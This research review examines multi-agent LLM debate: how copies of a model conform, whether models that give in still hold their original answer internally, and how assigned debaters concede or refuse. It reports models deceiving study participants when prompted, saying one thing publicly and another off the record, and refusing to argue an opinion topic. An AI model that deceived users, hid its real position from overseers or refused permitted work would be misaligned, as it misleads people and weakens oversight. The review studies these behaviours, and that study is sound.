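A model can follow correct peers and still add nothing to the group's decision. Over the 5,200 cases in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, individual accuracy was 42.17% when copies of a model reconsidered alone and 45.87% when they read their peers' reasoning. But over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote of the five copies was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. Individual gains can disappear in a vote partly because a copy that joins an already correct majority raises average accuracy without changing the result. Debate with reasons also used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone, at 7,019 per question against 4,469. A vote on the first answers, with no second round, was right 76.22% of the time and used 3,500 tokens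 per question.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had already argued that voting accounts for most of the gains that others credit to debate. They tested groups of five copies of a small model on seven question sets. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a vote on the first answers 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. But debate beat voting on some sets, including CommonsenseQA with Qwen.

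Their theory explains how debaters can influence each other strongly without becoming more accurate on average. It represents a model's belief as a number of units of weight on each possible answer. In each round, the model adds one unit to an answer for every group member, itself included, who gave it. Its new probability of answering correctly is

p_new = (a_right + c_right) / (a_total + c_total)

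where a is the weight before the round and c counts the answers just given. Suppose 6 of a model's 10 units are on the right answer, and each of the five copies gives that answer 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers will be right, so the expected probability is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 60%. Any one debate may drift towards the right or the wrong answer, but these movements cancel out on average.

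The result assumes that a model's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the model itself, and that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. The adjusted comparison for GPT-4o contradicts the second assumption. Average accuracy stayed roughly level in most of the tests by Choi and colleagues, but the theory does not easily explain their arithmetic results. After five rounds, groups of Qwen copies got 67% of the arithmetic questions right, against 81% for a single copy and 99% for a vote without debate.

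*The Cost of Consensus* makes a similar comparison over several rounds and adds a control for prompt length. Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna asked ten copies of a model to answer each question and then revise twice. In debate, each copy read the other nine copies' reasoning. In self-correction, each copy received the same kind of revision prompt with only its own earlier answer. In the prompt-length control, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. The questions came from a maths set with awkwardly large numbers (GSM-Hard) and from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic (MMLU-Hard). The table gives the percentage accuracy of one copy's single attempt and of the group's vote after the last round.

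| Model and test | Single attempt | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

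Debate scored below self-correction in all six comparisons, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens. Qwen's accuracy on maths was more than twice as high after debate as after a single attempt, but it was slightly higher still when copies revised their answers without any peers.

The worst result, Ministral on maths, does look like damage from peers. Self-correction solved a problem that debate did not in 100 attempts, and in 56 of these, most of the debating copies had started with the right answer. But Qwen dropped right answers on maths about as often alone (6.2%) as in debate (6.9%). Its individual copies were slightly more accurate after debate (56.1% against 54.0%), although their vote was less accurate. Similarly, GPT-4o's individual gains did not carry over to the vote.

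Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes, and debate tends to make their mistakes the same. *Who Convinced Whom?* measures this loss with three copies per group. If ρ is the correlation between whether one copy is right and whether another is, the group has the error-correcting power of

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. That gives three voters if their errors are unrelated and one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies at first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left groups with the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 voters, depending on the model. After the same number of rounds alone, they had 1.70 to 2.10. Between 94% and 99% of initially split groups had become unanimous through debate, against about 36% of those that reconsidered alone.

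This is stronger evidence of peer influence than a count of changed answers, because the models had the same number of chances to revise in both conditions. The extra agreement did little for accuracy. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy over the initial vote by 1.2 points for two models and by 0.5 points for the third, though the smaller gain is uncertain. Debate also raised the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with reconsidering alone.

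All these experiments used copies of one model in unstructured discussion, and most of the models were small. Even so, some models scored higher with debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that a small reasoning model scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after debate and 87% after self-correction, though this was a single run of 100 questions. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral copies scored 62% on maths with debate and 50% without it, but it did worse with debate on MMLU-Hard.

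### Defect or sensible updating

Researchers disagree about what convergence between models means. Yao and colleagues treat much of it as sycophancy. So do Bertalanič and Fortuna, who think RLHF causes it by discouraging models from dissenting. Others regard many of the changes of answer as noise, or as a reasonable response to what other models concluded.

The rise in unanimous errors and the effect of filler on GPT-4o both support the first view. So does *Silent Dissent* (2026), which reports that models that gave in still represented their original premise internally. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Hussain and Nielbo told 23 open-weight models that four peers unanimously disagreed with them. When the peers were wrong, models gave up 22.8% of their right answers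 on MMLU, 54.8% on hard science questions and 71.0% on obscure factual questions. The study had no control that asked the models again without peers. But between 84% and 89% of the abandoned answers changed to exactly the peers' answer, and random instability would have spread them over other answers too.

Some of the evidence for sycophancy is weaker than it looks. Bertalanič and Fortuna report a "modal sycophancy rate" as high as 97.4% for their reasoning model, but this counts every copy whose answer matched the most common answer among its peers. Only 2.2% of the copies had changed their answer in that round, so nearly all of them already agreed. Their experiment also can't show that RLHF causes sycophancy, because they tested only models that had already been through such training. The 23 models in Hussain and Nielbo's study had all been instruction-tuned too, yet the share of correct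 MMLU answers they gave up ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%. If training does make models agreeable, its effect varies greatly from one model to another.

Several findings support the view that models update sensibly. Hussain and Nielbo found that models conformed most in the subjects where they were least accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects of MMLU. Models also accepted a correct answer from their peers 94.3% of the time on obscure facts, compared with 59.6% on MMLU. A person who was unsure of a date would reasonably defer to four others who agreed on it. Peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who just stated their answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* reports a separate test, not limited to disputed questions, in which GPT-4o gave up an initially correct answer only 5% of the time when three peers were wrong and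 one was correct.

Choi and colleagues improved accuracy in debate by making models conform more. Under one rule, a copy of the model kept its answer whenever that answer matched the previous round's majority. Under another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, average accuracy was 75.2% with the first rule, 75.8% with the second and 70.8% with neither. Nearly all of the gain came from arithmetic and school maths, and both rules were less accurate than a simple vote. The result therefore shows only that following the majority can be better than unguided discussion.

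Deference may therefore be sensible for each model and still harm the group. When the peers are copies of the same model, their agreement is weak evidence, and it becomes weaker once they have read each other's answers. This seems to explain most of the results better than agreeableness alone, although it doesn't explain why empty filler persuades GPT-4o.

If giving in to peers is a defect, the obvious remedy is to tell models to resist. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested a prompt that told GPT-4o to change its answer only for a concrete reason, not merely because others disagreed. The prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points on cases selected with the answer key, in which GPT-4o was right, consistent when answering alone and at high risk of giving in. Nobody has the answer key in practice, so the paper next selected cases using only what was known after the first answers, such as how many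 peers disagreed. This information predicted fairly well which copies of GPT-4o would adopt a peer's answer, but not which would be wrong to do so.

The prompt made GPT-4o less likely to change its answer, but no better at distinguishing its peers' right answers from their wrong ones. In the fifth of cases with the highest predicted risk, the prompt reduced harmful adoption by 1.44 percentage points and helpful adoption by 2.12 points. Switches from one wrong answer to another fell by 5.48 points. Accuracy fell by 0.77 points, well within the margin of error.

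Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off with five such prompts. The most effective one raised the share of correct MMLU answers that models kept against wrong peers by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of corrections they accepted from right peers by 15.3 points. Asking models to reason step by step before answering was the only approach that improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, and it did so only in subjects, such as maths, where models could work out the answer. Hussain and Nielbo did not test the same reasoning without peers, so some of the apparent gain in accepting corrections may come from models that would have found the right answer alone.

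## Checking whether a debater that gives in has changed its mind

Social psychologists distinguish private acceptance, where people come to believe what a group says, from public compliance, where they say it without believing it. The two look the same in a transcript. A no-peer control can't separate them either, because it only tests whether peers caused the switch. In the concert debate, an experimenter could have asked the first model for its answer again, out of the other model's sight. This could have recovered the right answer if the model was only going along with 38.4, but would have produced 38.4 again if it had really changed its mind.

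Researchers use two methods to check whether a debater that gives in has changed its mind. They ask the model for its answer where the other debaters can't see it, or they examine the numbers that the model computes internally as it answers.

### Asking in private

The simplest check compares what a model says under pressure with what it said before. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, asked six Qwen and Llama models multiple-choice questions without any hint of what others thought. They then told each model that the user believed a particular wrong answer, and asked whether the user was correct. Their measure, stance-change sycophancy, covers the questions on which the model had chosen a different answer from the user's:

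stance-change sycophancy = |different answer alone ∩ endorses the user| / |different answer alone|

A model that disagrees with the user on 200 questions but endorses the user's answer on 30 of them scores 15%. Before discussion, such endorsements were rare and came mainly from a few models. Qwen2.5-14B endorsed wrong claims in several subjects, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B almost never did. The models then discussed the user's claim for several rounds, and telling each one how sycophantic its peers had been in earlier tests raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points. However, the user was always wrong, so anything that made the models more suspicious of agreement would have helped.

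Kasprova and colleagues describe these as questions on which the model "privately disagrees", but the model gave its private answer before it saw the user's claim. A model that later endorses the claim may have changed its mind, or it may be inconsistent, since choosing among four answers is a different task from judging one. To find out whether a model still privately disagrees, an experimenter has to ask it again in private after the others have spoken.

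In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play roles such as a senior academic and a junior researcher deciding whether to submit a manuscript. At every turn, each copy gave its position twice, once to its partner and once off the record, with a promise that the partner would not see the second answer. The two positions normally differed in about 3% of turns. When the prompt gave one copy a reason to stay on good terms with its partner, such as a debt or a future grant, that copy's positions differed in about 40% of turns. Averages for individual models ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

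The scenarios had no right answer, and a model playing a junior researcher may stay in that role when it answers off the record. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the off-the-record answers as the model's real beliefs. The same problem is worse in YS's *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), where the prompt supplied the private opinions too. Between 64% and 94% of the models' public statements did not oppose a policy that the prompt had told them to dislike. But the prompt also told them that they wanted to fit in, and YS counted neutral statements as conformity. When the prompt left out that goal and the suggestion that most others supported the policy, the range was still 52–92%. These results show that a model can keep an assigned opinion to itself, but not what it would think unprompted. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) isolates the effect of an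 audience with a smaller change to the prompt, which tells the model either that its peers will see its name beside its vote or that they won't.

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern on factual questions. Models adopted a false answer privately but seldom endorsed it publicly. Ten copies of a model discussed a question for 16 rounds, and the researchers told one or three of them, the attackers, to keep asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the remaining copies for its answer privately, in a separate call. Without attackers, 0.6% of the copies ended with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8% and three raised it to 60.5%, averaged over six models and three sets of questions. Across all rounds with three attackers, the remaining copies gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns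 but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%.

In one discussion, the attackers claimed that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, but he was born in Amsterdam. A copy named Grace privately answered Orchies both before and after the second round. In the chat, however, it noted that many of the others had come across Amsterdam and asked about the discrepancy. A reader of the transcript would probably think Grace doubted the attackers' claim.

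The private question asked for an answer based on the model's knowledge and the discussion, so Grace might just have been reporting what the group had said. To test this, Huang and colleagues went back to the saved discussions and asked each copy for its own view. Of the false answers, 86.4% stayed false and 9.1% changed back to the true answer. So the copies had mostly adopted the false answer, at least while they could see the discussion. Copies didn't have to state an answer in the chat, but that doesn't explain the gap between their private and public answers. Those that gave the true answer in private rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns, whereas those that gave the false answer in private endorsed it in only 34.3% of theirs.

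Public agreement may also come before a private change of mind. Some copies spoke first in a round while still giving the true answer in private. Of those that endorsed the false claim, 27.8% gave the false answer privately after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. Copies that were already less sure of the true answer may have been more likely to endorse the claim, so the difference doesn't show that conceding caused the switch.

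Private answers are easy to collect from any model. An experimenter can ask for one before the discussion and after each round, using the same wording each time, and keep the replies out of the transcript. In assigned-side debate, the first question has to come before the model learns its side. But a private answer is still text the model writes after reading the same discussion, so the same pressure may affect it.

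### Reading a premise that nobody stated

In *Silent Dissent*, Ziang Ni and Peng Zou looked inside the model instead. They first tried to read its preferred answer, a multiple-choice letter, at the moment it replied. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell the model which letter to report regardless of its own answer. In 1,000 cases where the two letters were known to differ, the readout never ranked the model's own letter first. They then decided to look for a step in the model's reasoning instead of its answer.

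Their example asks for "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Answering takes two steps: the Sagrada Familia is in Spain, and Spain's capital is Madrid. The test goes as follows:

1. The model completes the sentence alone and answers Madrid.
2. Three scripted peers all answer Rome. Neither they nor the model ever mention Spain.
3. A moderator asks the model to complete the sentence again.
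4. Just before the model begins its answer, the researchers check whether its internal state represents Spain.

If the model answers Rome while representing Spain, it is still working out the premise of the answer it gave up.

The check relies on how a language model produces words. The model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. After the last layer, the model converts these numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring ones are the likeliest to come next. A method called the logit lens applies that final conversion to an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer early. Earlier layers may store information in a different form, so the Jacobian lens translates it first:

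logit lens scores = W × norm(h)

Jacobian lens scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h is the layer's activations, norm rescales them, and W is the final conversion. The matrix J estimates, from ordinary text, how a small change in that layer's activations would change the last layer's activations.

Ni and Zou counted Spain as represented in a layer if the lens ranked it among the top 100 of at least 128,000 vocabulary entries. They averaged this over layers they had chosen in advance, then subtracted the result for an unrelated country that the discussion never mentioned. A score of 0 means Spain was represented no more than the unrelated country, and 1 is the maximum. The table gives the average score for models that gave in, first with their own earlier answer visible and then with it hidden.

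| Model | Gave in | Original premise | Gave in, answer hidden | Original premise, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The Sagrada Familia example only illustrates the method. Three of the four models never gave in on a question about capitals, and most of the cases behind these scores concern where people were born or studied. The researchers also used only facts that the model could complete correctly, both step by step and as a whole. The score of 0.85 comes from only 54 cases because Qwen3.5-4B rarely gave in.

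A model might represent Spain only because it can see that it earlier answered "Madrid". In the hidden condition, Ni and Zou replaced that answer with a note that the model had submitted one. All four models still represented the original premise when they gave in, so they could work out the premise from the question alone.

Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's previous answer from it also raised its rate of giving in from 8% to 89%. The questions and the peers' messages were the same, so nearly all of this model's apparent independence depended on seeing that answer. Llama gave in less often with its answer hidden, so the effect isn't general. Still, anyone comparing conformity between two debate formats needs to know whether each one showed the models their own previous answers. Kasprova and colleagues, for instance, did not show them in their discussions.

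Llama's score of 0.03 does not show that it was persuaded, because a low score can simply mean that a model did not work out its own answer. In a further control, a coordinator ordered the models to give a wrong answer whatever they believed, without trying to persuade them. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.25, and the other three scored between 0.00 and 0.04.

A high score is more informative, but a model can represent a premise without believing it. The question names the Sagrada Familia, so a model may represent Spain just from reading the question. Except for Llama, models that gave in also represented the premise behind the peers' answer (Italy, in this example) more than models that had only seen a peer mention that answer. The signal for the original premise is also fairly faint. When the researchers counted only the top 10 entries instead of the top 100, the score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and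 0.00 for the others.

Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the original premise in models that had given in, to see whether it could still affect the answer. At the most effective setting, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of trials with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated premise. With Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. Strengthening the original premise had no such effect on Gemma or Llama. The results give some reason to describe giving in as compliance for the Qwen models.

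All four models are small by current standards, and the scripted peers repeated a single sentence without giving reasons. Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate freely, but only Llama gave in on known facts often enough to analyse. Its 29 cases had an average score of 0.20, even with the earlier answer in view. For every model, a vote based on the copies' internal states after one round of free debate was slightly less accurate than a vote on their stated answers.

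### Correct answers overwritten inside the model

Other researchers have traced a model's answer through its layers, and several conclude that social pressure overwrites it. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to questions, always naming a wrong answer. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed little preference for any answer in the early layers. Without the user's opinion, a preference for the correct answer developed from about layer 16 of 32. When the opinion was included, that preference never became strong, and the user's answer dominated by about layer 19.

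Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attributed wrong hints on medical questions to people of different ranks. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the letter of the correct answer from a model's activations when there was no hint. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe was right over 90% of the time. When a hint from a physician had changed the model's answer, the probe's accuracy in the late layers fell to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Joswin and colleagues call this the erasure of the model's knowledge.

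That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model that is about to output B will probably represent B at that point, whether it believes B or is only complying. The failed control in *Silent Dissent* shows this problem, since a similar readout could not detect the preferred answer of a model that was following an order. One of the medical examples also suggests that Gemma still had the right knowledge when it gave in. It correctly worked out that a patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, which listed it as high.

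Pressure from peers may act at earlier layers than pressure from a user. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read arguments from three other models, all for the same wrong answer. Replacing its activations at any one layer from 18 onward with those from a run without peers restored 96% of the lost probability of the correct answer. They located the damage in layers 14 to 18. The arguments alone changed 36% of the answers the model had known. Adding a statement that all three perspectives agreed raised this to 81%, so most of the effect came from the stated consensus.

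Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested models that had not had instruction tuning or RLHF. In 10 of 12 comparisons, these models gave in at least as often as the finished versions. RLHF therefore can't be the only source of conformity, and it may even have reduced conformity in the models they tested.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for a signal that a claim is false rather than for the correct answer. Across twelve open-weight models, many of the same attention heads, which move information between words, responded to both false statements and users' mistaken beliefs. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements stayed at about 70%. A model's agreement with users can therefore change a lot while its ability to recognise errors stays the same. The late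 override was strong in this small model but absent in Llama-3.1-70B, so the layers at which small models give in are a poor guide to what happens in larger ones.

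## Assigning a side the model thinks false: concession and refusal

A model that gives in during free-answer debate drops its own answer for someone else's, but in assigned-side debate it usually drops a side the experimenter chose and returns to the answer it would have given anyway. In the concert problem, Bob has to defend 38.4, and a model that can do the arithmetic will probably notice that the answer is 40. Bob can make the best case he can for 38.4, concede, argue for 40 from the start, or decline to take part.

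### Early debates about maths and general knowledge

Khan and colleagues found that questions about stories suited debate much better than question sets such as MMLU or AQuA, a collection of algebra problems. To defend a wrong answer to a maths problem, a debater has to write a solution that contains a mistake. When the debaters couldn't find a convincing argument, they often conceded, or acknowledged the subtle errors they had introduced to reach the assigned answer. Changing the prompt did not fix this. Khan and colleagues blamed RLHF, which rewards honesty, and expected helpful-only models to do better.

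They did not test that explanation, and honesty training is unlikely to be the full explanation. The debaters rarely conceded when they had to defend false answers about stories. A long story contains plenty of quotations that can make a wrong answer look right, whereas 38.4 is hard to defend once someone checks it by adding 20%. The debaters may also have been less certain that the wrong answers about stories were wrong. Concession therefore seems to depend on how defensible the false side is, as well as on how the model was trained.

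The concessions did not make debate useful on these question sets. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it was less accurate than the best single-model method on nine of ten sets. A concession is little help to a judge of the same ability as the debater, because the judge could probably have detected the error without it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved similarly in a small experiment in 2024–25, in which they debated 50 questions without extra training and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged. In several debates on algebra, college maths and physics, both models dropped their assigned answers partway through, sometimes for an answer that was not among the options. Some debaters admitted their mistake and proposed working out the answer with their opponent. In one debate, Claude wrote in a note to the human evaluator that it knew it was supposed to hold its position, but that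 a mathematician had to admit when an argument was definitely wrong.

The prompts may have encouraged this. They told each model to act as an expert in the field for the academic subjects, and described it as a skilled debater for a set of yes-or-no questions. People expect a debater to keep arguing where a mathematician would admit an error. But the subject and the role changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

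### Refusing to take the side

Some models refuse before the debate starts. When Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InspireDebate*, asked Llama-8B for a reasoned argument that we should abandon marriage, it replied that it couldn't provide one. A small Qwen model also frequently refused sensitive topics. The researchers attributed the refusals to safety training, although related models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, seemed largely free of the problem.

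These refusals differ from Bob's difficulty with 38.4. Whether to abandon marriage is a matter of opinion, so a model can argue for abandoning it without stating anything it knows to be false. Llama-8B was presumably avoiding a controversial subject, and a model that does this might still argue for a wrong answer in arithmetic. Safety training can also make a model take less part in a debate without refusing. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) had groups of models discuss harmful requests without assigning sides. Strongly aligned models such as GPT-OSS gave safe responses but rarely engaged with the other models.

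An outright refusal is at least easy to detect, and an experimenter can rerun the debate or drop the question. But dropping questions can bias the results. If models mostly refuse the sides they find hardest to defend, the remaining debates will make them look like better advocates than they are. If the judge sees the refusal, it works like a concession and may reveal the answer.

### How often models concede

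The most detailed counts come from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

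The researchers told the advisor model which answer to argue for, often the wrong one. In the prompt, they gave it permission to lie, explained that the participant had agreed to possible deception and would learn the truth afterwards, and told it not to change its answer under any circumstances. They had already revised the prompt to reduce the concessions they saw in early tests.

This arrangement is closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody was assigned to argue for the other answer. The participants also didn't know that the advisor had been given a side. They were told only that it might not always be correct.

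GPT-5.5 then labelled every conversation in which the advisor gave up, conceded or changed its mind. The advisor was a model in 2,949 conversations and a person in 614.

| Conversations | Share with a concession |
|---|---|
| All with a model as advisor | 4.0% |
| Model argued for the true answer | 1 of 1,467 |
| Model argued for the false answer | 8.0% |
| False answer, participant already agreed | 2.6% |
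| False answer, participant disagreed | 11.0% |
| False answer, first conversation | 1.9% |
| False answer, fifth conversation | 13.3% |
| False answer, sourdough question | 54% |
| All with GPT-5 (fourth experiment) | 0 of 702 |
| All with a person as advisor | 6.4% |

Models almost never conceded when they had the right answer. When they had the wrong one, they usually did as the prompt asked, and 94% of those conversations contained false claims. Any honesty training these models had received did not stop them from lying when the prompt gave them a reason and permission. Of the 119 concessions, 14 came in conversations where the participant already agreed with the model, so it had nothing to gain by correcting them.

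One question produced 48% of all concessions. It describes a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asks when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, but some models had to argue for day 5. That is very hard to defend, because a jar half full on day 5 would be full on day 6. Without this question, the concession rate for false answers would have been about 4.4% instead of 8.0%. Eleven of the 30 questions produced no concessions. An average over a question set can therefore be a poor guide to how a model will behave on a particular question, and adding or removing a few questions can change the average a lot.

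Jones and colleagues suggest that concessions rose from the first conversation to the fifth because models follow instructions less reliably as their context grows. All five conversations with a participant stayed in the same context, so the instruction not to change the answer became more distant with each one. But the fifth conversation was also harder by design. The model agreed with the participant in about half of the earlier conversations and in none of the fifth ones. If every concession in the first conversations came from a disagreement, the rate among those disagreements would have been about 3.8%, still well below the 13.3% in the fifth.

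The choice of questions may explain some of the remaining gap. In the third experiment, the fifth conversation always concerned the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always had to argue against that answer. The sourdough question made up 11% of these final questions, compared with 7% of the earlier ones. Testing whether long contexts cause concessions would require the model to discuss the same question early with some participants and late with others.

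GPT-5 made no concessions in the fourth experiment's 702 conversations, which is impressive, but it argued for the true answer in most of them and had to defend a false one in only about 225. Jones and colleagues had also removed six questions, including the two with the highest concession rates. On the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of conversations where its answer was false. At that rate, GPT-5 would have conceded about ten times, so the drop to zero is unlikely to be chance. Jones and colleagues think GPT-5 may simply follow instructions better. It was no more truthful, since 96% of its conversations in defence of a false answer contained false statements, about the same share as for GPT-4.5.

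These counts depend on GPT-5.5's labels. In a sample of 140 conversations, two human raters agreed 96% of the time on whether there had been a concession. But concessions were rare, so the raters would have agreed often by chance, and their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect). The sample came entirely from the third experiment, so nobody checked the labels' accuracy for GPT-5 or for human advisors.

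Searching transcripts only for concessions, such as "you're right", misses many conversations in which the model never argued for its assigned side. Jones and colleagues noticed such cases and had GPT-5.5 label them separately as non-compliance. It found them in 5.4% of the conversations where a model had a false answer and 1.5% of those where it had a true one. Only 30% of these non-compliant conversations also had the concession label. Models conceded or never argued their side in about 11% of the conversations where their answer was false, counting conversations with both labels once.

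Concession also made a large difference to the outcome. Among participants who initially disagreed with the model, 71% adopted its answer when it did not concede, compared with 8% when it did. Some of this gap would exist anyway, because participants who argue well are both harder to persuade and more likely to make the model concede. Still, it is unsurprising that people seldom adopt an answer after its advocate has abandoned it.

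People who had to argue for a given answer conceded more often than the models, in 39 of 614 conversations, and 41% of those concessions came in their first message. They also argued less successfully for answers they didn't believe. In the final conversations, people arguing for a false answer they had chosen themselves persuaded 43% of participants who disagreed, while those who had originally chosen the true answer persuaded only 26%. People can struggle to defend a side they reject even though they have had no RLHF, which is another reason to doubt that honesty training fully explains the models' behaviour.

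An opposing debater would probably draw out more concessions than these participants did. Most conversations lasted about six messages, and only some participants challenged the advisor, whereas Alice's job is to attack everything Bob says. But debaters are usually prompted to expect an opponent, which may help them hold their position. The figures from Jones and colleagues are the best available guide to how concessions vary with the question and the model, but they don't give a rate that applies to debate.

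### How concessions inflate a judge's accuracy

The usual measure of a debate is how often the judge picks the right answer, and this rate rises when the debater with the wrong answer concedes. Suppose an experimenter runs 100 debates. In 30 of them, the debater with the wrong answer concedes, and the judge picks the right one. In the other 70, both debaters keep arguing, and the judge is right 42 times. The experimenter reports an accuracy of 72%, but accuracy was 60% (42 of 70) in the debates where neither side conceded.

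The same calculation works for any number of concessions, if the judge always goes against the side that concedes:

accuracy = c × w + (1 − c) × a

Here c is the share of debates that end in a concession, w is the share of those concessions that come from the wrong side, and a is the judge's accuracy in contested debates. In the example, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The average concession rate for false answers in the study by Jones and colleagues was 8%, and at that rate an accuracy of 60% would appear as 63%. At the 54% rate for the sourdough question, it would appear as 82%.

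The larger danger is on questions without known answers, where scalable oversight is supposed to help. In the example, w was 1 because the debaters always knew the right answer when they conceded. Suppose instead that the questions are so hard that the debaters' own opinions are right only half of the time. They still concede in 30 debates, but in 15 of these the right side concedes. Accuracy falls to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 57%. The same debaters and judge scored 72% in testing, and would now do worse than the 60% expected if every debate were contested. Khan and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the wrong side always concedes. Judges are then right 100% of the time, but the method is useless on questions that neither people nor the model can answer.

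Discarding the debates with concessions and reporting the 60% can understate the judge's accuracy with full opposition. Debaters are most likely to concede when the false answer is hard to defend, and a judge might have got many of those questions right anyway. If the judge would have been right in 27 of the 30 conceded debates, the accuracy with full opposition would have been 69%. As long as the conceded questions are at least as easy for the judge as the others, the true figure is between 60% and 72%. The experimenter can narrow this range by rerunning the conceded debates with a debater that keeps defending its side.

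Jones and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tested whether the truth is easier to argue for. They looked at 677 conversations in which the participant disagreed with the model and the model's earlier record did not affect the comparison. Models persuaded 81% of participants when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Models conceded in only 12 of these conversations, but excluding those raised the figure for falsehoods to 73% and left the difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers treat the smaller gap as a lower bound, because a participant who understood the question well may have caused the concession.

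Measuring how often a debater wins avoids rewarding concessions. Khan and colleagues recommend this measure for improving debaters, provided that each one argues both sides and faces different opponents. Suppose the model from the example meets an equally skilled opponent that never concedes. It wins 60 of the 100 debates in which it is assigned the right answer. In another 100, it is assigned the wrong answer, concedes 30 and wins 28 of the remaining 70 (40%). It therefore wins 88 of the 200 debates, or 44%, whereas an equally skilled model that never conceded would win half. Its concessions raise the judge's accuracy but lower its own win rate. The measure doesn't work when a model debates only copies of itself, because every loss for one copy is a win for the other.

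### Whether concession is a defect

Researchers who use debate to supervise models have good reason to regard concession as a defect, because it leaves the judge with the model's own opinion instead of a tested argument. If both debaters are copies of one model that has a misconception about the question, the debater assigned the right answer may concede, and the judge will then see both debaters agree on a falsehood.

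There is also a case for wanting models to concede, since a model that admits its answer is wrong protects the person it is talking to. In the study by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 never conceded, and when it argued for a false answer in the final conversation, 63% of participants gave up the correct answer they had started with. Claude's note to the evaluator was arguably more useful to an overseer than a skilful defence of the wrong answer would have been, because it was true and open about the instruction Claude was not following.

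A concession in that study was also excellent evidence that the model was defending the false answer, as 118 of the models' 119 concessions came from that side. But most of the questions were well-known puzzles that the models could answer correctly when not told to do otherwise, and there is no reason to expect concessions to be as reliable on questions that are too hard for the model. The absence of a concession was almost no evidence either way, since the model was defending a false answer in about 48% of the conversations without one, compared with 50% overall.

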